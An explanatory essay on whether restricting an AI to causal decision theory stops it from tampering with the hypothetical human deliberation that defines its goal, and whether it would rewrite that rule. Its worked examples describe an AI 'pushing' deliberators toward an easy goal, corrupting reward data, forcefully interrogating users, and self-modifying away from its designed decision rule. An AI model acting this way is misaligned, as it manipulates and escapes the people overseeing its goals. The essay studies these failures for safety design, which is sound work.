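# Causal decision theory as a safeguard against tampering, and whether it survives self-modification

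## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent picks the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to puzzles where an act is a sign of something good without helping to bring it about.

The same rule could serve as a safeguard in AI safety. Some proposals give an AI a goal that depends on what certain people would conclude if they could reflect for a very long time under ideal conditions. Nobody ever has to carry out this reflection, so the AI has no physical way to interfere with it. But the AI's choices may still be evidence about what those people would conclude, and an AI that weighs such evidence has a reason to act in whatever way suggests the most convenient conclusion. One remedy is to build the AI to consider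 only what its actions cause. However, if such an AI can rewrite itself, it may prefer to change how it reasons.

### A goal that depends on a hypothetical deliberation

Nobody knows how to specify human values completely enough for a powerful AI to act on them. One way around this, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "indirect normativity", is to describe a process that would work out the right values and have the AI follow whatever the process would yield. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to describe such a process precisely enough to make the goal a mathematical object. He claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling an AI.

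The construction has two ingredients, H and T. H is a mathematical model of one particular human brain, identified by brain-imaging data. T is an idealised computer with no limits on memory or running time. According to a reply under *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post in which Christiano shared the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, T could be either a Turing machine with an input tape or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.

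In the hypothetical, H sits at T's terminal. H might first create a pleasant place to work, and then some company, such as copies of H, emulations of other people, and perhaps people reconstructed from a simulation of a whole Earth. This population thinks about what would be good for as long as it likes, and the process eventually returns an output that determines the AI's utility, U. The AI's goal is to maximize U. The whole process is called a hypothetical deliberation, and the people who reason inside it are called deliberators, whether they are real, simulated or only imagined.

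The AI does not have to run any of this. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* likens the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which specifies one exact number that nobody can calculate. We can still know things about that number, and the AI is supposed to know things about U in the same way. People can guess that H would not end up favouring torture. An AI that reasons at least as well as people can make the same guess, and so avoid torturing anyone from the start.

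One commenter in the LessWrong thread doubted this last step. The commenter imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash of the data (a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original) and adding an instruction to search by brute force for the data that match it. U would be the same quantity as before. We could still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because we know where the data came from, but an AI that has only the formal definition could not. Someone replied that the AI could borrow the models that humans have of each other, by asking them if necessary. The first commenter did not see what the AI would ask, given that nobody knows how to formalise a word like "torture" for it.

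On any view of that exchange, the AI has to act for a long time without knowing what U is. This uncertainty makes the problem below possible, at least for an agent that treats its own acts as evidence. Such an agent can learn something about the result of the deliberation from what it finds itself doing, unless it has already worked out that result with certainty.

### The acausal-control objection

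A participant in the *formalizing value extrapolation* thread worried that the AI might use "acausal control" to get the simulated person to settle on "a definition that's easy to maximize". Acausal control is the forum's term for influence through correlation or logical dependence, without cause and effect. On further thought, the commenter called this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the deliberation returns.

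The deliberation is a piece of mathematics, so the AI can no more alter its result than it can alter the number of primes below a hundred. But the AI is a program, so its behaviour is a piece of mathematics too, and the deliberators have an unlimited computer on which to study it. They also have a reason to study it, because anyone who drafts instructions wants to know how the reader will carry them out. One comment in the thread suggests that the deliberators may partially simulate the AI, or reason about what it would do under the various definitions they might choose. If so, their conclusion depends on what the AI's program does, and the AI's actual choice is very good evidence of that.

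An example shows how the incentive arises. Suppose the deliberators are undecided between two definitions of the goal. The demanding one requires a world in which people flourish, and the AI could achieve 0.6 of it on a scale from 0 to 1. The easy one requires something trivial, which the AI could achieve in full. Before deciding, the deliberators run the AI's program to see how it would behave.

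Take first an accommodating AI, one that works hard under either definition. Deliberators who see this have little reason to compromise, so let the chance that they settle on the easy definition be 0.1. The AI can then expect

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

Now take a stubborn AI, which works for the easy definition and lets the demanding one fail. Deliberators who see this may decide that a poor goal the AI will pursue beats a good goal it will neglect. Let the chance of the easy definition rise to 0.8. The AI can expect

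0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

If the AI counts the correlation between its stubbornness and the result of the deliberation, it prefers to be stubborn, even though it has sent no message to anyone and the deliberation may never take place. Logical tampering is choosing an act or a policy because it correlates with a more convenient result that it does not cause. Causal tampering is the ordinary kind, in which the AI physically changes the deliberation, the data that go into it or the record of its result.

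The example depends on deliberators who look at the AI and then give way to what they see. Another commenter replied that the deliberators need not run the AI or listen to it. If they did neither, the AI could not influence them in this way, but there is reason to expect that they would look, because Christiano wanted them to govern the AI through the same link that worried the objector. In his version, the deliberation may do whatever it likes, including simulate the AI, before it returns a single number, which the AI tries to make large. He hoped that this would let the deliberators steer the AI in detail, and remarked that "the ems can watch the AI reasoning about the ems" (an em is an emulated person) when they decide how to hand out reward.

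The same commenter went on to distinguish two things that the AI might influence. The AI ought to raise the value that the finished definition assigns, since that is its job, but it ought to leave alone the work of the simulated researchers who prepare the definition. Only interfering with the researchers' work counts as tampering. A participant trying to reconstruct Christiano's thinking replied that this distinction may be only a safety heuristic, which the researchers could discard once they understood enough theory to deal with the AI safely. Both may be right. Researchers who understand enough can look at the AI without harm, but in Christiano's setup they must judge for themselves when they have reached that point.

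### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

Whether an AI has any reason to tamper depends on how it evaluates its options. Decision theorists have disagreed for half a century about how an agent should do this, and two cases illustrate the disagreement.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this.

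Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. It weighs each possible state of the world S by its ordinary probability given the act A:

$$EU_{E}(A)=\sum_i P(S_i\mid A)\,u(A\wedge S_i)$$

If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. With these sums, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

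CDT replaces the conditional probability with one that ignores what the act merely indicates. Among the several formulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, the one by David Lewis (1981) is the easiest to read:

$$EU_{C}(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,u(K_i\wedge A)$$

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. The act A appears in the utility but not in the probability, which is where the two theories differ. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made and the box is already full or empty. If p is the chance that it is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. In effect, the agent compares causal counterfactuals. It sets its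 own act by intervention, changes only what lies causally downstream, and leaves the rest of the world model unchanged.

The standard complaint against CDT is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT's defenders answer that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Whatever the predictor did, an agent that took one box would have had a thousand dollars more by taking both.

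The second case is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent and its identical copy, in separate rooms, each cooperate or defect. In each cell, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the copy's.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A CDT agent reasons that it cannot affect what its copy does in the other room. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and matches the agent's choice with probability r, the EDT agent expects 2r from cooperating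 and 3 − 2r from defecting, so it cooperates when r is above three quarters.

Logical decision theories, a family that includes functional and updateless decision theory, give the same answers as EDT in these two cases, but for a different reason. They treat a choice as the output of an algorithm. The agent considers what would follow from each possible output, everywhere that anyone runs or predicts the algorithm. In the dilemma, the same algorithm runs in both rooms, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has presumably modelled the agent's reasoning, so the model's output varies with the agent's.

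EDT and logical decision theories can recommend different choices. Suppose the predictor never examined the agent's reasoning and relied on a trait that happens to be common among people who take one box. Under EDT, taking one box may still count as evidence that the opaque box is full. Under a logical decision theory, the correlation is no reason to give up the thousand dollars, because nothing in the past ran or modelled the agent's algorithm.

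A decision is a Newcomblike problem when something outside the agent's causal control depends on a prediction or copy of its choice. An AI faces such a problem when deliberators study it, because they are predicting its choice, and if they run its program in full, the running program is a copy of it. An EDT agent and a logical agent therefore both face the temptation in the stubborn AI example. An EDT agent may face others, since it also responds to correlations that don't involve anyone simulating it. Its own conduct might be evidence about the sort of people who built it, and so about what people of that sort would conclude on reflection. This last point is an inference from how EDT works; no source makes it about Christiano's construction.

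### The causal restriction

The obvious move is to require the AI to reason as CDT does, evaluating its choices only by causal counterfactuals. This design requirement is the causal restriction. The AI may have any degree of uncertainty about the deliberation's result, but the probability it assigns to each possible result must be the same for every act it considers, because none of its acts causes any of those results.

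The restriction makes sense only in versions of the proposal where the deliberation returns a standard for judging outcomes in the world, a function from possible histories to values. The AI can then bring about histories that it expects to score well, so it has a reason to choose some acts over others. If the deliberation instead returns a bare number, as in Christiano's comments, nothing the AI does has any causal effect on that number, so every act scores the same and a CDT agent has no reason to choose one over another. A comment in the *formalizing value extrapolation* thread, though not about CDT, describes this arrangement as a trade between two parties who cannot affect each other. The AI has causal power over our world but cares only about a computation, while the people inside the computation care about our world but have no power over it. The AI is supposed to turn our world into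 a utopia, and in exchange they make the computation output a high value. A CDT agent would see no reason to keep its side of the bargain, because doing so would not affect the computation.

Nobody in that thread suggested CDT as the solution. One reply assumed that the AI would use some form of updateless decision theory, and the proposed defences all concerned what the deliberators should do. Restricting the AI to causal reasoning as a remedy for logical tampering with a hypothetical deliberation seems to be only an informal suggestion, with no paper devoted to it. Much of the case for and against it is therefore inferred from what decision theorists have shown about CDT in general. Closely related research uses causal diagrams to study what an AI has an incentive to influence, but it has mostly addressed questions such as whether an AI will let people shut it down.

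The same forum contains something like a safety argument for CDT, which is that causal reasoning would make an AI less vulnerable to blackmail, though not immune. In *an argument against indirect normativity* the poster reported a new objection to Christiano's approach and said that Christiano had agreed it was serious. The poster withheld the details because they involved "basilisks", the forum's word for scenarios in which an agent successfully threatens a victim who has only reasoned about it. A commenter replied that this sort of blackmail could let a remote attacker take over any AI that ends up with a logical decision theory, whether or not its goal is indirect. CDT agents would be vulnerable too, but only if they met other agents able to make credible precommitments. The commenter recommended developing a theory of how to resist blackmail rather than retreating to CDT.

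In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano leans against having designers choose a decision theory. His starting point looks causal, since he would like a powerful AI to pick the act a that maximises the expected value of U given do(a), where "do" is the standard notation for setting something by intervention. But he declines to say what "do" should mean. He proposes instead that the AI maximise the expected value of a second quantity, U′(a), defined as how good he would judge the *action* to be after idealised reflection. The deliberators would work out the right decision theory along with everything else, so the designers would not have to commit to a philosophical position that might be wrong.

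The causal restriction gives up that flexibility, and it probably has to give up some of it. An AI that maximises its expectation of U′(a) has beliefs about what the deliberators would say. If it holds those beliefs fixed as it compares acts, it is already obeying something close to the causal restriction. If it lets them shift with the act under consideration, logical tampering becomes possible again, but with the deliberators' verdict on actions as the target instead of their verdict on worlds. Somebody has to choose between these options before the deliberators' own view of decision theory can have any effect. *Indirect decision theory* does not discuss this, but it seems to follow from the construction.

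The value of the restriction depends on whether it removes the incentive to tamper and whether an AI that starts out under it would stay under it. The second is a question of reflective stability. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it, and is free to change it, would choose to keep it.

Defenders of CDT themselves concede an old reason to doubt that it has this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two sides over Newcomb's problem. On this view, a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will cause a favourable prediction. Acquiring the disposition is rational, even though taking one box is still irrational when the time comes. This is not a problem for a philosopher who wants to know which acts are rational, because CDT can be the correct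 account of rational choice and still recommend, in some circumstances, becoming someone who does not follow it.

Someone who relies on CDT as a safety feature needs the AI to keep using it, and whether the theory is correct matters little to them. Humans can change their dispositions only slowly and imperfectly, but an AI with access to its own code might install a successor theory, a new decision rule for itself or for an agent it builds, in a single step and for purely causal reasons. Christiano even hoped that the deliberators in his design would encourage such a change, with the AI thoroughly replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

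## How causal counterfactuals remove the incentive to tamper

The causal restriction is worth preserving only if it works while the AI obeys it. The argument that it does needs only a causal graph with three variables.

### The graph and the do-operator

Let L be the way the AI's algorithm behaves, A the act the AI takes, and D the result of the hypothetical deliberation. Even with a complete copy of its own source code, the AI may be uncertain about L, because it does not know what it will do until it has finished thinking. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from L to A because the algorithm produces the act, and another runs from L to D because the deliberators study the algorithm on their unlimited computer and what they find may influence their conclusion. No arrow runs from A to D, because the deliberators observe the algorithm on their own machine and nothing that happens in the AI's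 actual surroundings reaches them.

Given this graph, the joint probability splits into one factor per variable, each conditional only on the variables that have arrows into it:

$$P(L,A,D)=P(L)\,P(A\mid L)\,P(D\mid L)$$

An evidential reasoner considering an act a conditions on it. The act is evidence about the algorithm, and the algorithm's behaviour is evidence about the deliberation:

$$P(D\mid A=a)=\sum_l P(D\mid L=l)\,P(L=l\mid A=a)$$

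This usually differs from one act to the next, which is where the temptation to tamper comes from.

A causal reasoner intervenes instead. The operation do(A=a) sets A to a and deletes the factor P(A | L), which described how the act normally comes about. That leaves P(L)P(D | L), and summing over L gives

$$P(D\mid do(A=a))=\sum_l P(D\mid L=l)\,P(L=l)=P(D)$$

The act has dropped out, so no act can look better because of what it suggests about the deliberation's result.

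*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) illustrates the difference between observing an event and causing it with a burglar alarm. Someone who hears the alarm should think a burglar or a small earthquake more likely than before. Someone who sets the alarm off themselves learns nothing about either, though the security company is just as likely to call in both cases.

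The derivation does not depend on the deliberators running the AI's program. L could be any fact that influences both the act and the deliberation, such as the character of the people who built the AI. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses a general "hidden state" of this kind. In one example, the hidden state is whether a person has a parasite that makes people fond of cats. EDT advises against stroking a kitten because doing so is evidence of infection, while CDT recommends it because stroking does not cause infection. CDT ignores the correlation even though nobody in the example predicts or copies anyone else.

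The result depends on intervening at A. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out one of the logical decision theories, which differs from CDT in the variable the agent intervenes on. A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, while a functional agent intervenes on the output of its decision function. In the graph above, that output belongs to L, and the arrow from L to D remains after the intervention. A functional agent's probabilities for D can therefore vary with its choice, much as an evidential agent's do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) compares the theories systematically by treating CDT, EDT and functional decision theory as three operations on one graphical model.

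### Serving and pushing

An invented example shows how much this matters. The deliberation will yield either an easy goal, E, or a hard goal, H. The AI can serve, which means doing its best for whichever goal comes out. Or it can push, which means diverting some of its effort into behaving like an AI that only the easy goal could satisfy. The payoffs are these:

| | Easy goal (E) | Hard goal (H) |
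|---|---|---|
| **Serve** | 100 | 10 |
| **Push** | 95 | 5 |

Suppose that the probability of E is 0.9 given that the AI pushes and 0.1 given that it serves. EDT then gives

push: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 5 = 86

serve: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

and the AI pushes. A CDT agent has a single probability p for E and uses it for both acts:

push: 95p + 5(1 − p) = 90p + 5

serve: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 90p + 10

Serving is better by 5 whatever p is, so the AI serves.

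The evidential agent gives up 5 points for certain in exchange for good news about D. It would do so even if the correlation were much weaker than in the example, because EDT favours pushing whenever the probability of E given push exceeds the probability of E given serve by more than 5/90 (less than six percentage points). Everitt and colleagues similarly say that in Newcomblike problems the predictor need not be much better than chance if the stakes are high enough. They add that an AI is unusually easy to predict because the predictor may have its source code. In this example, the deliberators have the source code and unlimited computing time.

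The AI still serves even if noticing that it leans towards serving changes p, its estimate of E. That leaning gives it some reason to lower p, perhaps to 0.1, but serving then scores 19 and pushing scores 14. The lower estimate is bad news about the goal, and pushing would not improve the goal.

Serving wins at every p here because it is better under both goals. In other cases the AI's choice will depend on p, as it should. If we add a gamble worth 120 under E and nothing under H, an AI using CDT compares 120p with the 90p + 10 it expects from serving, and takes the gamble when p is above one third. So the AI has a reason to estimate p accurately, and may put effort into doing so. The restriction only stops it from favouring an act because taking the act would raise the estimate.

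When Everitt and colleagues extend the two theories to sequences of actions, they find one natural version of CDT and two of EDT, which differ in whether the agent treats only its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. In all three, the agent also learns about the hidden state from its past actions. An AI that has served for a year under the causal restriction may therefore conclude that it is the kind that serves, and that the deliberators, having seen this, probably chose H. This is ordinary learning, and the conclusion played no part in the choices that led to it. It may even be a small reason not to push, because an AI that pushed today would treat its own action tomorrow as evidence for E, and would then plan using odds that it now considers wrong.

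The do-operator also works better than conditioning when an AI is certain of what it will do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that such an agent assigns probability zero to every other action, so conditioning on one of them means dividing zero by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability. In the three-variable graph, an intervention on A doesn't require this, because it deletes the factor that contains the zero.

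### What the deliberation has to return

The payoff table assumed that the deliberation returns a standard for judging the world, which the causal restriction needs. Write v_d for the standard that result d lays down, and W for the actual history of the world. The AI's expected utility is then

$$E[U\mid do(a)]=\sum_d P(D=d)\sum_w P(W=w\mid do(a))\,v_d(w)$$

The act a appears only in the probability of W, so the AI can raise its expected utility only by changing the world's history.

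If the deliberation instead returns a bare number n, which simply is the AI's utility, the act disappears from the formula, and this is why a CDT agent is then indifferent between all its acts:

$$E[U\mid do(a)]=\sum_n P(D=n)\,n$$

Part of the appeal of Christiano's original version is that a logical agent can work with a bare number. The forum post *Controlling Constant Programs* discusses programs that take no input, so the code alone determines the output. Newcomb's problem can be written this way, with a function world() that calls the function agent() to decide whether to fill the opaque box, calls it again to work out the payment, and returns the total. Although world() doesn't take the agent's choice as an input, an updateless agent can still reason about which output of agent() would make the total larger, because its own code is part of the calculation. Another post, *Difference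 between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, describes an agent with a "correlator" that searches for proofs that two functions must return the same value because their code is alike. A correlator could tell an AI which features of its own program the deliberators' answer depends on, which the AI would want to know before tampering.

Someone in the *formalizing value extrapolation* thread asked how two arrangements differ. In the first, simulated people output a utility function for the AI to maximise. In the second, they run that function themselves, and the AI maximises the number that comes out. The difference may be small for a logical agent, but a CDT agent has something to work towards only in the first arrangement.

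The two-stage goal also makes precise the thread's distinction between controlling the utility value, which is the AI's job, and controlling the researchers who define it. The researchers produce D, and the utility value is v_D(W). The AI affects this value through W but cannot causally affect D. If the researchers produced a bare number instead, that number would itself be the utility value, and the distinction would disappear.

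Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect reward, have arrived at a similar two-stage design for more practical reasons. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent whose reward comes from a predictor, a program that learns from human-supplied data how good a course of events is. The agent first simulates what would happen under the policy it is considering, then simulates what data people would have supplied if it had followed a fixed default policy. The predictor learns from this hypothetical data and scores the history from the first simulation. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its future data. However, the agent can't ask for the information it needs, and must rely on the default policy to have led to situations that produce useful data.

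*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) tests a version of the design in a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the function, while other squares let the agent change the settings itself. An optimal standard agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The counterfactual agent predicts what the reward function would have become if it had gone to the user and stayed there. If it has already learned how the user makes corrections, it predicts that diamonds would be rewarded and collects them.

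An AI with a two-stage goal still needs the causal restriction. The goal removes the causal path from the AI's acts to the standard, but an evidential agent with the same goal could still treat its own policy as evidence of what data people would have supplied. Everitt and Hutter avoid this problem because they define the value of a policy π as expected utility given do(π). Their report does not discuss how the problem would affect evidential agents, so that claim is an inference from the formula.

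### Incentives to control a variable

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, gives a general test for whether an agent has a reason to influence something. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with nodes for the agent's decisions and utility. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting it, but there is an instrumental control incentive only if the agent can also influence the variable through its decision and gains utility that way.

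They define the incentive by comparing the agent's expected utility with what it would be if the variable took the value it would have had under some particular decision, and that decision affected utility only through the variable. There is an incentive if the two expectations differ under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to utility.

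In the serve/push example, the deliberation's result, D, has a large value of control. At p = 0.5 the AI expects 55 points from serving. If it could choose the result, it would pick E, serve, and get 100, so control is worth 45 points. But no causal path runs from the AI's act, A, to D. D therefore takes the same value under every act, the two expectations are equal, and there is no instrumental control incentive.

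The influence-diagram papers give an everyday example similar to the two-stage goal. A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change its users' opinions, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, although its posts may still change them as a side effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) has a separate term, "impact incentive", for an agent's tendency to influence something, whether the influence is useful to it or only a side effect. A hypothetical deliberation doesn't even have side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives the general rule that an agent with no path to an outcome cannot cause it, intentionally or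 otherwise.

Influence diagrams are better at ruling incentives out than at finding them. A missing path shows that there is no incentive, but a path shows only that there might be one, because the variable at the end of an arrow may not depend on the variable at its start. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) lists other weaknesses of the method. It cannot compare the strength of different incentives, it struggles when causal relationships change over time, and it requires knowing those relationships in advance.

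These diagrams assume that any variable not causally downstream of the decision has the same probability under every policy, which is the causal restriction itself. The theorem linking incentives to paths therefore describes only what a causal reasoner would do. For an evidential or logical agent, the absence of a path from A to D does not rule out an incentive to tamper. The results are thus not independent evidence that an AI with a hypothetical goal will leave the deliberation alone.

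### Where the guarantee runs out

The argument above depends on there being no arrow from A to D. If someone physically runs the deliberation and the AI's goal refers to whatever the computers print, the AI can interfere with the computers, the printout or the people feeding in the data. CDT gives it no reason not to do this and may recommend it. The usual remedy is to define the goal in terms of the mathematical result and treat the printout only as evidence of that result. The inputs must also be beyond the AI's influence. Brain-imaging data meet this condition if they are collected before the AI starts running. The AI could tamper with data collected later, or with a description of itself that someone takes from the machine after it has begun to act.

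An AI that cannot alter the result may still do unwelcome things to discover it. When the gamble is available and p is one half, an AI that doesn't know the result does best by gambling, with an expected score of 60 points. If it knew the result in advance, it would gamble under E and serve under H, with an expected score of 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 10 = 65. Finding out therefore raises its expected score by 5 points. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues find the same problem in their designs, where the agent no longer gains by corrupting what people tell it but does gain by getting more information out of them, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

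A stranger difficulty arises if the deliberators run the AI's program in full. The copy they run reasons just as the AI does, so the AI may wonder whether it is the copy being watched. Let s be the probability it gives to this, and suppose that it cares about the real world either way. If it is the watched copy, pushing raises the chance of E from 0.1 to 0.9. E is worth 90 points more than H whatever the real AI does, so pushing gains 0.8 × 90 = 72. If it is the real AI, pushing loses 5. A CDT agent therefore pushes when 72s is greater than 5(1 − s), which is when s is above roughly 6.5 per cent. This argument is an inference from how CDT treats uncertainty about one's own location, and no source makes it about a hypothetical deliberation. It is strongest when somebody actually runs the deliberation. If nobody does, there is no watched copy, and the AI could reasonably set s to zero.

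An AI that is sure where it is still needs a definition of its own act. Demski and Garrabrant consider two robots with the same code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should choose as if it were steering both. They say it depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". If A means the electrical output of one machine at one moment, no arrow leads from A to D. But if A means what this program does wherever it runs, A includes the run that the deliberators are watching, and do(A=a) changes D. The equations of CDT are the same in both cases, so the designers have to choose the narrow meaning and find a way to make the AI's world model use it.

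The arrows in the causal graph also have to point the right way. D is a mathematical fact, so no physical experiment can show which way the arrows around it point. An AI that learned its own causal graph from correlations might draw an arrow from A to D, and would then tamper while still following CDT. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes the general problem in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*. Most physical laws work equally well backwards in time, so modellers can often draw an arrow in either direction, and their choice changes the result of a causal counterfactual.

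In Armstrong's example, a juror has learned that the accused took part in a brawl, but the judge tells the juror to reason as if the accused had not. A causal counterfactual sets the brawl to false and cuts the links from its causes. The juror still remembers a journalist mentioning the brawl, and may explain this by a conspiracy to frame the accused, which would make him innocent. An evidential counterfactual cuts no links, so the juror must also explain the accused's gang tattoo, perhaps by supposing that a mad tattooist is at large. A closest-world counterfactual changes the juror's observations as well, and imagines the most similar world with no brawl, no remark and no tattoo. Armstrong adds a fourth kind, in which people who know too much about the matter to imagine it otherwise reason from the nearest model that a non-expert might hold.

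These methods can give the AI different incentives when it chooses between serving and pushing. An evidential counterfactual is P(D | A=a), which brings back the incentive for logical tampering. A causal counterfactual gives P(D), provided the graph is right. The closest-world method could give either result, depending on which world where the AI pushes counts as most similar. If the AI's algorithm is the same in that world and only a single output differs, D would not change. If the AI runs a slightly different algorithm there, the deliberators would have seen something different too, so D could change. Armstrong leaves the measure of similarity for later work, so the method does not yet determine which result follows.

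Depending on how the designers write the goal, the AI may also need a counterfactual about the deliberation itself. Christiano's formal definition avoids this because the mathematics has a definite output whether or not anyone runs the process. A looser goal, such as "what these people would conclude if they reflected for a thousand years", requires the AI to suppose something it knows did not happen. If the AI used a causal counterfactual that kept all its present observations, it might imagine a secret project that hid a thousand years of reflection from everyone, and predict the conclusions of the sort of people who would run such a project. A closest-world counterfactual seems more sensible for that supposition, although the AI still needs a causal one to evaluate its own acts.

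## Why a causal reasoner would replace its own decision theory

An AI under the causal restriction compares its acts by their effects. Rewriting its own decision rule is one of those acts, and the AI will do it if the effects are good enough. The argument that they often would be has four premises:

1. The AI can change its decision rule, or build another agent with a different rule and hand its work over.
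2. The AI expects Newcomblike problems in which someone will predict its behaviour from what it has become by then, so its present choices affect the prediction causally.
3. In those problems, another rule leads to better results than CDT does, by CDT's own standard.
4. The change gains the AI more than it costs.

If all four are true, CDT recommends giving up CDT. The argument does not require the AI to treat its acts as evidence or to imagine its algorithm producing a different output, so an AI that obeys the restriction perfectly has no grounds for rejecting the argument.

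### Committing before the prediction

Suppose an AI learns on Monday that a predictor will scan its program on Tuesday and then fill the boxes for Newcomb's problem, which the AI will face on Wednesday. If it still uses CDT on Wednesday, it will take both boxes, because by then nothing it does can affect what is in them. But on Monday it can still affect the contents by rewriting itself to take one box, since the scan will then show a one-boxing agent and the predictor will put in the million dollars.

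The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that it is uncontroversial that anyone able to commit before the prediction should do so. He means a strong form of commitment, called binding in the literature, in which the agent turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decision.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives figures for the gain, using a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, fills the second box if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. A CDT agent that sees the million takes the thousand as well, so it nearly always finds the second box empty. Its expected winnings are

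0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

(The paper's printed sum leaves out the extra thousand in the lucky case and would come to 10,990, but the total it states is 11,000.) Now let the agent bind itself beforehand to take only the second box if it is full, while remaining free to take the thousand if it is empty. It can then expect

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars.

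The condition accounts for the last ten dollars, since an agent bound to leave the thousand behind in every case would expect only 990,000 dollars. The conditional commitment is worth 979,010 dollars more than no commitment, so an agent with a one in a thousand chance of ever facing this problem should pay up to 979 dollars for the ability to bind itself.

An EDT agent would make the same commitment, because without it, the agent would take the thousand too once it could see the million. At that point, its choice provides no new evidence about what is in the box. Agents using either standard theory therefore have a reason to change it.

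### Theories that recommend themselves

This way of testing a decision theory predates the concern with AI. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem. He called a sequence of decision problems a "world" and asked which theory a given theory would recommend for the whole sequence, which is sometimes a rival theory. A theory that recommends its own use is called self-recommending, the older term for reflectively stable.

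Meacham (2010) made the idea exact in *Binding and Its Consequences*. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every possible decision problem, and a perspective is a set of degrees of belief and a set of utilities. A theory is self-recommending from a perspective if the comprehensive strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest from that perspective.

We shouldn't expect any decision theory to be self-recommending from every perspective. Someone who saw a coin land heads, but knows they will forget this before they can bet on it, would like their future self always to bet on heads. Someone who will later care only about money has reasons to restrain their future self. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go and not drink, but may rightly stay at home because they expect to give in. None of these cases counts against the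 theory the person uses. Meacham sets them aside by considering only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep their values and follow their decision rule. Even for these agents, neither CDT nor EDT is always self-recommending.

An AI might also have some of the excluded problems, such as poor memory or unstable values, and might modify itself to fix them. That would not threaten the causal restriction, because the AI could fix them and keep using CDT. The precommitment argument applies to an AI that has none of these problems and would still choose to change its decision rule.

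### The same change, accepted early and refused late

In the Newcomb example, the AI accepts on Monday a change that it would refuse on Wednesday. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, examine this reversal in a case with four steps:

- At t=1, a CDT agent has an opportunity to modify itself.
- At t=2, someone copies it.
- At t=3, each copy has an opportunity to modify itself.
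- At t=4, the two copies play the prisoner's dilemma.

At t=1 the agent has not yet been copied, so any change it makes to itself will cause the same change in the copy. If it remains a CDT agent, both will defect and it will get 1. If it turns itself into a cooperator, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the change.

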